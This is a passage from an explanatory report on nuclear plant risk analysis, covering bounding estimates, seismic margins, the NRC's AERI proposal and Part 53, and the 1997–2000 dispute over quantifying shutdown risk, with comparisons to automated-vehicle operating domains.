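The conservative figure of 8 minutes is probably on the safe side, but it is a bound only if the plant's rules prevent the crew from draining earlier, draining further or starting with hotter water. The representative figure of 16 minutes may be useful for planning. However, if the crew drains the plant two days earlier than usual, the fuel will give off more than 14 megawatts and the water may boil sooner. A crew that relied on the representative figure early in the outage would have 8 minutes less than it expected.

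NRC's *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Methodology*, an unfinished draft guide for reactors with very low risk, uses "demonstrably conservative" for an estimate that the actual risk is very unlikely to exceed. Unlike a strict bound, such an estimate allows a small chance that the actual risk is higher.

### What makes a bound valid

Let X be the set of cases and R(x) the risk in case x. A number B is a valid bound if

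B ≥ R(x) for every x in X

The difficulty is to show this without calculating R(x) for each case, since that would be the full model the analyst hoped to avoid.

The bound has to cover every case in its set, including those that cause the same harm in a different way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, describes a possible gap of this kind. Under the proposed rule, applicants would calculate an "unmitigated dose" at the site boundary, and a dose below 25 rem (250 millisieverts) would put them in a lower hazard tier. They would assume that an extreme external event had disabled equipment throughout the plant, and rely only on the inherent properties of the radioactive material. This works well for a loss of cooling. But in some very small reactors,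 a sudden surge in the chain reaction could do much more harm if the shutdown system also failed. The committee could not tell from the draft guidance whether applicants had to consider this case. If they don't, the "unmitigated" dose could be lower than the dose from a real accident.

A bound also applies only to the consequence the analyst derived it for. At Surry, an accident at full power was the worse case for early deaths, but not for cancer deaths. The NRC staff allow for this in their draft guide by advising applicants to analyse more than one severe accident if a design has several of similar likelihood whose releases differ in timing or chemistry.

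Finally, the inputs have to be pessimistic in combination. A large pipe break lowers the pressure in the reactor quickly, so low-pressure pumps can add water, while a small break can leave the pressure too high for them. An analyst who takes the largest break as the worst case may therefore miss the accident in which these pumps can't add water.

The combination must also include likelihood. Suppose a mild disturbance occurs once in ten years and leads to core damage in one of 100,000 cases, while a severe one occurs once in 10,000 years and leads to core damage in one of 100. Each contributes 10⁻⁶ per year, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst who models only the severe disturbance, because it is the worst case, calculates only half the true risk. A valid bound multiplies the total frequency of both disturbances by the higher of the two core damage probabilities, which gives about 10⁻³ per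 year. This is 500 times the true risk, so the bound's usefulness depends on the risk limit.

### What a bound can decide

If the bound is below the limit, the analyst can stop, because the true value must also be below it. If the bound is above the limit, the true value could be on either side.

Take the hypothetical reactor from the first section, whose power operation contributes 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year and which spends 10% of the year shut down. Suppose its analysts have no shutdown model but can show that no part of an outage, transitions included, carries a risk of more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Shutdown then contributes at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the total is at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant meets a target of 10⁻⁴. The bound is above targets of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so it can't show whether the plant meets them. The true total was 1.66 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the first and misses the second. For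 either target, the analysts would have to tighten the bound, build a model or restrict the mode.

People may also mistake a bound for an estimate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the public could be alarmed by a large unmitigated dose, which is used only to decide how robust the plant's equipment needs to be.

If even a deliberately optimistic analysis exceeds a risk limit, the plant also fails to meet that limit under any better model. Wood and colleagues used an optimistic extreme to test how much the reliability of FLEX, the portable backup equipment, matters. They assumed a 0.3 probability that FLEX fails and the same probability that the crew fails to keep the steam-driven feedwater pump running without electricity. Where the steam generators could remove heat, both had to fail, so the combined probability was 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the other states, only FLEX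 was available, so the probability was 0.3.

These values gave the 49% reduction in shutdown core damage frequency (CDF) described earlier. If neither measure ever failed, the reduction would be 66%, so a better estimate of their reliability could not show a larger benefit than that. Raising both failure probabilities to 0.5 lowered the reduction to 37%. A value of 0.5 is pessimistic, but the true probabilities could be higher still, so the lower bound on the reduction comes from the original model, which gave no credit for the equipment. Wood and colleagues concluded that a detailed reliability model would add very little for their project, though they thought regulatory work, such as assessing a real event, might need one.

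The same calculation would not be enough to decide whether to buy a second set of portable generators. That decision would need the detailed model, because almost all the benefit comes from reducing the risk from losses of offsite power. By subtraction, these losses contribute roughly 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year if the equipment never fails and 4 × 10⁻⁶ if both probabilities are 0.5, which is more than ten times as much.

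### The cost of uneven pessimism

Pessimistic assumptions compound when inputs are multiplied together, so an analyst who doubles each of five inputs gets a result 32 times too high. The Safety Case Forum considers over-conservatism relatively common and lists larger, more complex and more expensive safety cases among its symptoms.

An overestimate of total risk can still be useful, but overestimating the risk in only some parts of a model can lead to wrong decisions. For example, analysts might estimate the hypothetical reactor's risk realistically for power operation and drained shutdown, but use a bound for ordinary shutdown that is ten times too high.

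| Operating state | True contribution per year | Reported contribution | True share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power operation | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 54% | 29% |
| Ordinary shutdown | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 52% |
| Drained shutdown | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 36% | 19% |

The least important state now appears to be the most important. The table also understates the benefit of halving the time spent drained, which cut the true total by 17% in the first section but cuts the reported total in this model by only 3%. If the pessimistic rate for ordinary shutdown were above the drained state's rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the safer schedule would appear more dangerous in the model.

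The reference-plant study may contain a mild version of this, because its assumption about restoring offsite power penalises the flooded-cavity states more than mid-loop. In their draft guide, the NRC staff prefer realistic inputs for this reason. They accept slight conservatism elsewhere in the analysis if it causes no important distortion, and ask applicants to discuss any distortion it does cause.

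### Assumed bounds that failed

Both of the following mistakes treat one mode as a bound on others without anybody checking that it is one.

For years, analysts assessed reactors at full power and assumed that the results covered shutdown. Full power bounds decay heat, but the results for Grand Gulf showed that it does not bound the hourly risk of core damage or the amount of radioactive material that escapes. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor made a similar assumption about the effect of steam on the chain reaction at low power.

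The same assumption can make shutting down for repairs look cautious when it is the riskier choice.

The other mistake is to report the contribution of mid-loop, the most feared shutdown state, as the risk of the whole outage. This leaves out all the other hours, and at the reference plant the flooded-cavity states contributed more to the yearly risk than mid-loop did. To turn mid-loop into a bound, an analyst would have to apply its rate to every hour of the outage, show that no other state has a higher rate for any hazard, and add the risk from transitions between states.

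### Seismic margin assessment

American regulators have accepted a different kind of simplified analysis for earthquakes. A company can ask the NRC to certify a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. Without a site, analysts don't know how often the ground will shake, so they can't calculate a core damage frequency from earthquakes. *Guidance on Probabilistic-Risk-Assessment-Based Seismic Margin Assessments for New Reactors* (Xu, 2011), an NRC staff paper, describes the alternative that the commissioners approved in 1993, in which analysts work out how strong an earthquake the plant could withstand.

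Analysts start with the accident sequences that lead to core damage or containment failure, as in a full PRA, and list the equipment and structures involved. For each item they draw a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of ground acceleration. The acceleration at which this probability reaches 1% is the item's HCLPF ("high confidence of low probability of failure") capacity.

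They then calculate each sequence's capacity from its items, using the strongest item if all of them must fail and the weakest if any one failure is enough. The plant's capacity is the lowest among all the sequences, and it must be at least 1.67 times the plant's design peak ground acceleration.

In an invented example, a plant's design acceleration is 0.30 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, so the plant needs a capacity of at least 0.50 g. One sequence occurs only if the diesels (capacity 0.45 g) and the steam-driven pump (0.60 g) both fail, so its capacity is 0.60 g. Another occurs if the switchgear building alone fails, at 0.55 g. The plant's capacity is the lower of the two, 0.55 g, so the design passes even though the diesels are below 0.50 g. Xu notes that only the items that determine a sequence's capacity have to meet the limit.

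The method gives a limit on the shaking but doesn't estimate how often stronger shaking will occur. A plant with a capacity of 0.55 g could have little earthquake risk at one site and considerable risk at another, as the Surry team's comparison showed. The result also can't be added to a core damage frequency. Xu acknowledges that earlier margin assessments of operating plants could not produce the same risk insights as a PRA.

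The analysis should cover low power and shutdown as well as full power. But the guidance relies mainly on the part of the PRA standard for earthquakes at power, and the fragility curves describe the plant as designed. During an outage, workers may have removed a pipe's supports, and its real capacity could then be far lower than the curves indicate. Later checks might not catch this, because a company that wants to build the design must add site effects, such as soil liquefaction, and verify the finished plant before first loading fuel, when no outage has yet taken place.

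### AERI: one accident in place of a PRA

The Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) goes further and replaces the whole PRA. The NRC staff proposed it for Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant for many types of reactor. The first version of the rules had two branches, and AERI belonged to Framework B, which the NRC described as similar to the traditional way of licensing light-water reactors. According to NRC's *Alternative Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Approaches to Advanced Reactor Regulation* (2024), the staff first planned to require a PRA from every applicant under this framework, but developed AERI after stakeholders argued that some designs, particularly very small reactors, might not need one.

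A design qualifies if its worst accident would expose somebody 100 metres away to no more than 10 millisieverts in the first four days, a further 20 in the rest of the first year, and 5 in each later year. The applicant may not count on pumps or other active equipment to meet these limits. It may count on a passive feature only if the feature needs no actuation and no operator, would survive the accident, and can't be defeated by credible human error. The last condition matters for outages because it would arguably rule out counting on a containment door that workers could leave open.

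The NRC staff set out these main steps:

1. Identify the accident with the largest consequences, or combine features of several into one. This is the "postulated bounding event".
2. Calculate its dose at 100 metres and check it against the entry conditions.
3. Assign it a frequency, calculate the risk to people within 10 miles, and compare the result with the NRC's safety goals.
4. Search the design for severe accident vulnerabilities, such as dependence on a single component, or "cliff edges" where a small change has an abrupt effect.
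5. Derive insights about which hazards, failures and human actions matter most.
6. Check that the plant has several independent layers of defence.
7. Keep the evaluation up to date, at least every five years.

AERI drops the probability model but keeps a broad scope, because the search for vulnerabilities has to cover all operating modes and all sources of radioactivity. Many conventional PRAs model power operation in great detail but have a narrower scope. An applicant who uses AERI gives up the other uses of a PRA, such as calculating how long a plant may safely run while a piece of equipment is under repair.

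Step 3 caused the main dispute. Without a PRA, the applicant has no calculated frequency for the bounding event. The staff offered a default of once per year, which represents the combined frequency of all initiating events at a light-water reactor. This default sets λ to 1 per year and p to 1 in the accident rate λp from the first section, which means assuming that every disturbance leads to the worst accident.

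The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Break With Reality* that a reactor could not suffer its worst accident, return to service within a year and suffer it again, for 40 years. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, and the undamaged one beside it took six years to restart. The institute also calculates that somebody who never moves away would receive about 25 rem (250 millisieverts) from one accident, with 2.5 rem in the first year and 0.46 rem in each of the next 49, and about 1,000 rem from 40 accidents. It recommends assuming one accident per licence period instead.

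The 1,000-rem figure mixes two separate tests. The staff state explicitly that the dose limits in step 2 apply to a single accident and involve no frequency. Only step 3 uses the yearly frequency, which is one acceptable option, and the applicant may justify another. Multiplying a rate by a consequence gives a number that the true risk can't plausibly exceed, without assuming that the plant will be rebuilt each year.

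The default is still very demanding. About 1.8 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the safety goal of 0.1% allows an added risk of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Under the common assumption of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a yearly accident would meet the goal only if the average dose within 10 miles were below about 0.04 millisieverts. The entry conditions allow 30 millisieverts at 100 metres in the first year, over 800 times as much. Dose falls steeply with distance, so some designs could pass, but others might qualify for AERI in step 2 and still fail step 3. Assuming one accident in 40 years would raise the permitted average dose to about 1.4 millisieverts.

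The institute's proposal would make AERI easier to use, but it in effect assumes that at most one disturbance in 40 leads to the worst accident. This is very likely true for a well-designed small reactor, but proving it would require estimating how often the defences fail, which is what a PRA does. The staff responded by accepting other frequencies case by case. An applicant can therefore use the unrealistic default frequency or propose another, which may require the extra analysis.

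### What became of AERI in Part 53

The NRC affirmed the final Part 53 rule on 25 March 2026. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the rule's effective date as 29 April 2026. AERI's status had changed by then. In 2024 the NRC staff were discussing AERI alongside three options for further rulemaking, one of which would have put methods like those of Framework B into guidance instead of the regulation.

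The final rule appears to leave some room for alternatives to PRA. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, had asked the NRC to require a "risk evaluation" that could use a wider range of methods. It cited the commissioners' direction that either a PRA or other qualitative or quantitative methods could meet the requirement. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the final rule expands its language on alternative risk approaches. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, describes applicants as proposing "appropriate systematic risk assessment techniques", but also calls PRA central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning.

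None of these accounts mentions AERI's entry conditions or its yearly accident, so they do not establish that the method was kept under its own name. This would matter to an applicant because AERI offered a fixed test that a company could apply early in the design. Under a general permission to use other techniques, the company would have to persuade the NRC that its own bound was valid.

### Keeping the system out of the mode

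An owner who can neither model a mode nor bound its risk can forbid it. Nuclear plants do much of this through technical specifications, the operating rules in a plant's licence. These rules specify which equipment must work in each operating mode and what the crew must do, and how soon, if it doesn't. For example, the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors require two working residual heat removal (RHR) loops during cold shutdown when the coolant loops are not full.

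A plant can also avoid a dangerous state by reordering its work, as Wood and colleagues suggest for mid-loop, though this may lengthen the outage. Suppose the hypothetical reactor replaces its drained week with two extra weeks of ordinary shutdown, losing one week of power operation. Its core damage frequency falls by about a third, from 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ per year. At 1,000 megawatts and an illustrative $40 per megawatt-hour, the lost week of generation costs nearly $7 million.

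Restricting one operating mode also pushes the system into another. When an American nuclear plant can't meet its specifications and no more specific instruction applies, the standard rule gives the crew 37 hours to reach cold shutdown. This makes sense only if cold shutdown is safer, which it may not be when the residual heat removal (RHR) equipment is damaged.

Makers of automated vehicles use the same approach. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a company has designed its driving system to work, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi company that has not tested its cars in snow can leave snow out of the domain and keep the cars in the depot when it snows, but then customers can't rely on the service in winter.

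ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, explains why forbidding a mode can be worthwhile. It covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a camera system misclassifies a white lorry as sky. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can redesign the system to handle a known hazardous scenario or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. Unknown hazardous scenarios, often called "unknown unsafe", are harder to deal with, and engineers look for them through road testing, simulation and analysis. Restricting the domain helps here too, because a smaller domain contains fewer of them. Bounding the risk doesn't help in the same way, because an analyst can't show that the bound covers a case nobody has thought of.

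Restrictions can fail because people do not know why they exist, as with the minimum number of inserted control rods at Chernobyl. They can also fail because nothing enforces them. After a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla's Autopilot did not prevent drivers from using it on roads it was not designed for.

The system can also enter a forbidden mode unintentionally, as when the leak at Wolf Creek drained coolant from the reactor. Suppose the hypothetical plant bans the drained state, but leaks and mistakes still put it there once in 100 years, and one in 3,000 of those entries leads to core damage. The banned state then contributes 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency, more than half of what the planned week contributed. An unplanned entry may be more dangerous than a planned one, because nobody has closed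 the containment or brought in extra staff.

For a vehicle, leaving the domain usually means handing control to a person or stopping, and neither is always safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre Cruise's engineers had designed to reduce risk after a collision, and dragged her about 6 metres.

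## The dispute over how much of shutdown risk to quantify

A plant owner can model an operating mode, set an upper limit on its risk, or avoid using it. In the late 1990s, the NRC had to decide how much modelling to expect for shutdown. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted risk estimates for every phase of an outage. The five commissioners who head the agency mostly thought that plants already knew enough to control the risk, and in March 2000 they turned down most of the research needed to produce those estimates.

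### The argument for a full model

The case for quantification has four steps, which the committee and the NRC's staff put forward at different times:

1. The risk of low-power and shutdown operation is comparable to the risk of power operation.
2. The NRC judges changes to a plant by their effect on total risk.
3. Qualitative methods can't supply the total or show which contributors matter most.
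4. Analysts therefore have to model shutdown.

Comparisons of shutdown risk with the risk at power were at first based on two plants, Surry and Grand Gulf. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Establishing a Benchmark on Risk During Low-Power and Shutdown Operations* (April 1997) called shutdown risk at these plants "a significant fraction" of the risk at power. By June 1999, the committee was using the stronger word "comparable". Two months earlier, plant owners had presented their own estimates at an NRC workshop, some of them much higher.

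In *Proposed Rule on Shutdown Operations* (1996), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the staff that Surry and Grand Gulf did not represent American reactors well, and that each plant's study had concentrated on a single high-risk state. The committee compared this narrow focus with the older habit of treating the largest pipe break as the worst accident. Such an approach could produce a wrong estimate of the risk, or lead owners to adopt practices that increased it.

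The committee also argued from recent events. The Wolf Creek crew lost coolant in hot shutdown, a state that the earlier scoping studies had treated as too safe to be worth quantifying. At Haddam Neck, nitrogen entered the reactor vessel through wrongly set valves for more than three days and pushed the water down to about three feet below the flange. At Cooper, operators needed more than an hour to find out where 10,000 gallons from the refuelling cavity had gone. More than half of the recent events that led the NRC to send an augmented inspection team happened at low power or during shutdown, although reactors spend most of the year at power.

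Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC wrote for owners who want to use risk estimates to justify a change to their licence, concerns the total risk of the plant. Mark Cunningham, of the NRC's research office, explained this at the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Meeting of the Joint Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1999), but admitted that the guide was not very precise about how to include shutdown. When the guide was still a draft, the committee had asked for approximate ways to estimate the shutdown contribution where no detailed model existed.

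The committee's June 1999 letter accepted that the industry's qualitative tools were valuable for managing a particular outage. But those tools could not estimate the combined risk of all future outages, which the committee thought regulation needed. The NRC also needed numbers because owners wanted to do some maintenance while the plant was running instead of during outages, and the staff could not judge that change without estimating the risk in both conditions.

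### Decisions that need the total and decisions that don't

The NRC accepts less quantification than this argument seems to require. The NRC's current Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets acceptance limits intended for comparison with a full-scope assessment. But it also allows a qualitative treatment of missing modes if the owner can show that those modes would not change the result.

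A crude upper bound on shutdown risk can be enough to meet the NRC's limits. The NRC will consider an increase in core damage frequency (CDF) of less than 10⁻⁶ per year without a calculation of the plant's total CDF. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner has to give reasonable assurance that the total is below 10⁻⁴. In the hypothetical reactor from earlier sections, operation at power contributes 9 × 10⁻⁶ and shutdown at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even with an increase of 10⁻⁵, the total could not exceed 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit.

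The bound is much less useful for estimating the change in risk. Suppose moving a diesel overhaul from power operation into the outage lowers the power contribution by 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year but raises the shutdown contribution by 3 × 10⁻⁶. Analysts who model only power operation would see a safety improvement, although the plant's total risk has risen by 2 × 10⁻⁶. Knowing that all shutdown risk is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ would not reveal the mistake. They would need a tight bound on the change, or a model that covers the diesel's role in each shutdown state.

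The committee was therefore right about moving maintenance between power operation and shutdown, and about ranking equipment by importance, but it overstated its case where a decision depends only on whether the total risk is below a generous limit.

### The shutdown rule

While this argument went on, the staff tried to regulate shutdown without waiting for better estimates. The NRC published a proposed rule in October 1994 and received many comments. The staff rewrote it and announced the new version in NRC's *Issuance for Public Comment of Proposed Rulemaking Package* (1997), also known as SECY-97-168. The new version added spent fuel pools but dropped low power, hot shutdown and the transition from hot to cold shutdown, although Wolf Creek had lost coolant in hot shutdown less than three years before. The staff dropped these periods because they concluded that standard technical specifications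 already protected the important safety functions during them.

Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, did not object to publishing the new version of the rule for comment, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected in *Proposed Rulemaking for Shutdown and Fuel Storage Pool Operations* (1997). The committee thought the staff's risk estimates were largely judgement and the rule would be vulnerable to a hostile review. The NRC's guidelines for weighing costs and benefits also barred the staff from counting safety measures that plants had adopted voluntarily, so the estimates probably overstated the risk considerably.

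A year earlier, the committee had expected that an interim rule based on engineering judgement would reduce risk. It now recommended against issuing one because no numbers supported that judgement. It still wanted enforceable requirements, but hoped the staff and the industry could develop them together, since the proposed rule largely required a minimum of what plants already did.

Commissioner Greta Dicus reported in October 1997 that no majority had formed. She favoured publication to continue the debate, and mentioned French work and two nearly finished Spanish studies that had raised serious concerns about shutdown. According to NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 1997*, the commissioners issued their decision on 11 December. The shutdown rule never took effect. The staff had intended it to be section 50.67 of the regulations, which now contains an unrelated rule about radioactive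 releases in accidents.

### How plants managed outages

The voluntary measures came mainly from NUMARC 91-06, a guideline that an industry association published in December 1991. It asks outage planners to protect five safety functions: removing decay heat, keeping enough water over the fuel, preventing an unwanted chain reaction, being able to close the containment, and keeping electrical power available. Planners also look for "higher risk evolutions", activities or conditions that make the loss of one of these functions more likely. *Development of a Shutdown Qualitative Risk Assessment Standard* (Shanley, 2007) gives work in the switchyard as an example. The event at Vogtle, the year before the guideline appeared, began with a truck in the switchyard.

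Planners typically give each function a colour according to how many layers of protection remain. Shanley describes a common scale:

| Colour | Protection for the function | What planners do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very high | Apply normal work controls |
| Yellow | Adequate | Consider shortening the period or adding protection |
| Orange | Reduced; typically one more failure removes it | Plan in detail, with contingency measures |
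| Red | Unable to support the function | Do not enter the state voluntarily |

By 2007, nearly all American operators used colour-coded qualitative methods for cold shutdown and refuelling. Work crews can easily understand the colours, but the colours don't distinguish six hours at orange from six days, and there is no rule for how many yellows equal an orange. Shanley's proposed standard for such methods excluded internal floods, fires and earthquakes. At its most demanding level, users were to link the colours to quantitative estimates, which would have brought back part of the modelling that a colour scheme is meant to avoid.

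### The case for managing the risk

The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, expressed the sceptical view at the November 1999 meeting, although he signed the letters asking for more research. He asked why anyone would expect a large risk from a plant that was shut down. He thought the events that worried people could equally be evidence that crews easily detected and corrected mistakes, since every one had ended well.

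Tom King, of the research staff, answered that response times in some states were about an hour, not days. South Texas stopped other work during its riskiest configurations and assigned people solely to watch the water level and the cooling. Another member, George Apostolakis, suggested judging shutdown by core damage and also by how often crews lost cooling or water, which would make a string of successful recoveries look less reassuring.

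The commissioners considered a four-part plan that Travers, the head of the NRC's staff, sent them in January 2000. The plan was to help the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write a shutdown standard, improve the NRC's own guidance, develop better methods for assessing human error and releases after core damage, and study other areas that might matter to risk.

Commissioner Nils Diaz supported only the standard. He accepted that the calculated CDF during shutdown could be comparable to that at power, but argued that "a few, short periods of well-recognized vulnerabilities" accounted for most of it. During those periods the core gives off far less heat than at power, the coolant is at low pressure and less radioactive material remains, so crews have more time to act. Plants already had NUMARC 91-06, and a new paragraph of the maintenance rule, (a)(4), required them to assess and manage the added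 risk from maintenance. He thought that after thirteen years of study, the agency would improve safety more by managing the remaining uncertainty than by quantifying it further.

Jeffrey Merrifield reached the same result by considering costs. He borrowed three questions from the advisory committee's own review of NRC research: whether the issue was holding up the agency's goals, what specific results would improve, and what would happen without the knowledge. He concluded that the staff had not shown that the last three parts of the plan would make plants safer or decisions better, and that the benefits of those parts did not justify the money.

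### The vote of March 2000

Richard Meserve, the new chairman, was more worried. He thought the models then in use could miss combinations of failures that were less obvious than dangers such as low water or lost cooling. Transitions concerned him because the plant may still be hot and under pressure, which leaves less time to respond. He also expected competition to shorten outages and crowd more work into them. He noted that new, risk-based technical specifications might let a plant with broken equipment stop at hot shutdown instead of going on to cold shutdown, although pressure had worsened the loss of coolant at Wolf Creek.

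Yet Meserve also voted against three of the four parts. He considered new guidance premature until better methods existed, and wanted the work on human error to continue within ATHEANA, an existing NRC project. In place of the fourth part, he asked the staff to compare their own tools with the industry's. Dicus would have approved some of the fourth part. All five commissioners approved the standard.

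By then, the committee's own request had shrunk. In 1997 it wanted a benchmark study of representative plants, covering every phase of shutdown and including fires and other external events. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-00-0007, "Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research"* (13 March 2000), it asked only for a review of the staff's tools, support for the standard and work on human error within ATHEANA. It added that shutdown risks remained high even after plants had applied their methods for managing configurations, and that the NRC's studies had not examined transitions in detail. Diaz, Merrifield and Edward McGaffigan, a majority of the Commission, had already voted in February.

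In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2000), the commissioners expanded the work on the standard to include identifying which operating states it should cover and which shutdown events mattered most to risk. They supported this work for a year by redirecting the effort proposed for the rejected parts. The research office had already told the committee that it had about $400,000 for shutdown work that fiscal year and nothing afterwards.

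### How the claims have held up

The reference-plant study, still a draft in 2025, supports the claim that shutdown risk is of the same order as power risk. Even excluding fires and earthquakes, it estimated the plant's shutdown risk without the portable FLEX equipment at about a quarter of the median risk for American reactors at power. That does not make the two risks equal, but shutdown risk is much larger than someone might expect from a plant that is switched off.

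The evidence is mixed on whether shutdown risk is concentrated in Diaz's short, well-recognised periods. The Electric Power Research Institute's finding that peaks account for 85% of a typical outage's risk supports him. So does *Technical Challenges Associated with Shutdown Risk when Licensing Advanced Light Water Reactors*, by the NRC analysts Pohida and Mitman. Drawing on their reviews of operating pressurised-water reactors and new designs, they attribute roughly 80% of low-power and shutdown risk to drained conditions. At the reference plant, however, the drained states contribute only about a quarter of the total, less than the two long states with a flooded cavity. The team's assumption about restoring offsite power may exaggerate this result, but the question arose only because the team modelled the whole outage.

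Planners might have caught part of the problem with a colour scheme. Only one train of emergency power is available in the flooded states, so they could rate electrical power yellow or orange, depending on whether they count the grid connection as a separate layer. They would know from that rating to protect the remaining diesel, but they could not learn from it that these weeks might contribute more risk than mid-loop.

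Diaz also exaggerated the advantage of a cool core. He compared about 3,000 megawatts at full power with a few megawatts during shutdown, a thousandfold reduction. But a reactor normally shuts down automatically at the start of an accident at power, so its safety systems don't have to remove 3,000 megawatts either. An hour later, the fuel gives off roughly 1% to 1.5% of full power, or 30 to 45 megawatts. Early in an outage the figure may be 14 megawatts, as in the earlier heat balance, which makes the advantage a factor of two or three. Thomas Kress, a member of the committee, had raised a similar doubt at the 1999 meeting. The drop in pressure does help, because low-pressure pumps can then add water. Diaz put that drop at a factor of a thousand, but going from 2,200 pounds per square inch to atmospheric pressure is a factor of about 150.

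His claim that crews generally have longer to respond was better supported. Owners told the 1999 workshop that the tightest period was about the first 100 hours after shutdown. But the exceptions, such as early mid-loop operation, are the cases that matter most. His statement that the radiological risk falls by at least a factor of ten fits the estimate of early deaths at Surry but not the estimate of cancer deaths at Grand Gulf, which was higher for cold shutdown than for power operation.

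FLEX is the best evidence for Diaz's case for managing risk without quantifying it. Plants bought the equipment without waiting for a shutdown PRA, and it roughly halved the reference plant's estimated shutdown risk. But the model was needed to show how little the equipment helped at mid-loop before refuelling, because an owner relying on the general benefit of portable pumps would have had no reason to notice.

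Merrifield's objection about cost looks stronger in hindsight, because the reference-plant study was still unfinished after fourteen years. The benefits are harder to measure, and the absence of core damage accidents at American reactors since the vote proves little. If about 100 reactors each had the reference plant's estimated shutdown risk of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, they would produce 0.03 accidents on average over 26 years. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of seeing none would still be about 70%. The same arithmetic weakens Diaz's remark that shutdown events had never had measurable consequences.

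Meserve's concern about less obvious combinations has the clearest later support. Designers of some new reactors counted on water flowing by gravity from a tank into the reactor if the pumps failed, with the coolant circuit open at the top of the pressuriser. Pohida and Mitman explain why this may not work early in an outage. If cooling stops, steam can rush up the pipe to the pressuriser fast enough to carry water with it and hold it there. The weight of that water can cancel the height difference that drives flow from the tank, and a gauge connected to the pressuriser may show more water than the core has. Applicants had to add a lower vent or stop counting on gravity.

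The staff find such omissions mainly by asking careful engineering questions rather than by calculation, which is relevant to the dispute. They first ask where the pipes, vents and gauges are and how workers take the reactor apart, and pay little attention to the numerical results until they have most of the answers. Applicants then typically add or redefine operating states, initiating events and branches of the event trees. However, the staff had an occasion to ask these questions because the applicants needed a PRA.

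His prediction about shorter outages is only half confirmed. Outages did become shorter, but Grobbelaar and colleagues found that losses of decay heat removal also became rarer. Each loss could still be more dangerous if the crew reaches mid-loop sooner. Stopping at hot shutdown may often be safer when equipment is broken, because the plant avoids the second peak in risk that the earlier NRC comparison found when crews switched to the residual heat removal system.

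### The Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism

In August 2000, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized nuclear plant risk studies as a whole in a report called *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards responded that October in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000). According to the committee, Lochbaum argued that the studies were seriously flawed, that they assumed workers would not make serious mistakes and reactor vessels would never fail, and that the NRC was using them in ways that increased the danger to the public. He wanted the agency to stop using risk information until analysts had fixed the flaws.

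The committee rejected most of Lochbaum's criticism. It pointed out that PRAs had first drawn attention to human error, and that they included vessel failure but gave it a very low frequency. Lochbaum had also treated different results for "sister" plants as a sign of poor analysis. The committee replied that such plants often do differ, as the two St Lucie units do in their fuel and control rods, although it conceded that the choice of analysts also affects the result. The NRC also considered safety margins and layers of defence in its decisions, as well as the PRA numbers.

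The committee largely agreed with Lochbaum on two points. Many PRAs covered only full power, and treated fires and shutdown less completely than other risks. Lochbaum had used outdated summaries because the updated studies were not public, a problem the committee said the NRC should fix.

Its defence was that an incomplete PRA is still useful for problems within its scope. This is reasonable, but someone has to establish that a problem is within scope. In the diesel example above, the change appears to concern power operation, and the model does not show that most of the change's effect comes during the outage. The committee had made nearly the same complaint in 1997, when it found no defensible basis for deciding how much to add to a power-only result.

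### Waiting for a standard

After the vote, the shutdown standard became more important than the commissioners probably expected. At the November 1999 meeting, the staff hoped for a good first draft around June 2000. The trial-use version, ANS/ASME 58.22, did not come out until 2015, and its writing group planned a new ballot for early 2019.

Under a policy the NRC's commissioners set in 2004, a plant's owner should assess the risk from an operating mode with a PRA that meets the relevant standard if that risk would affect a decision and NRC staff have endorsed such a standard. In the December 2020 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, the staff wrote that total risk includes low power and shutdown, but they endorsed a standard only for PRAs of plants at power. The guide leaves bounding analyses to NUREG-1855, the guidance by Drouin and colleagues.

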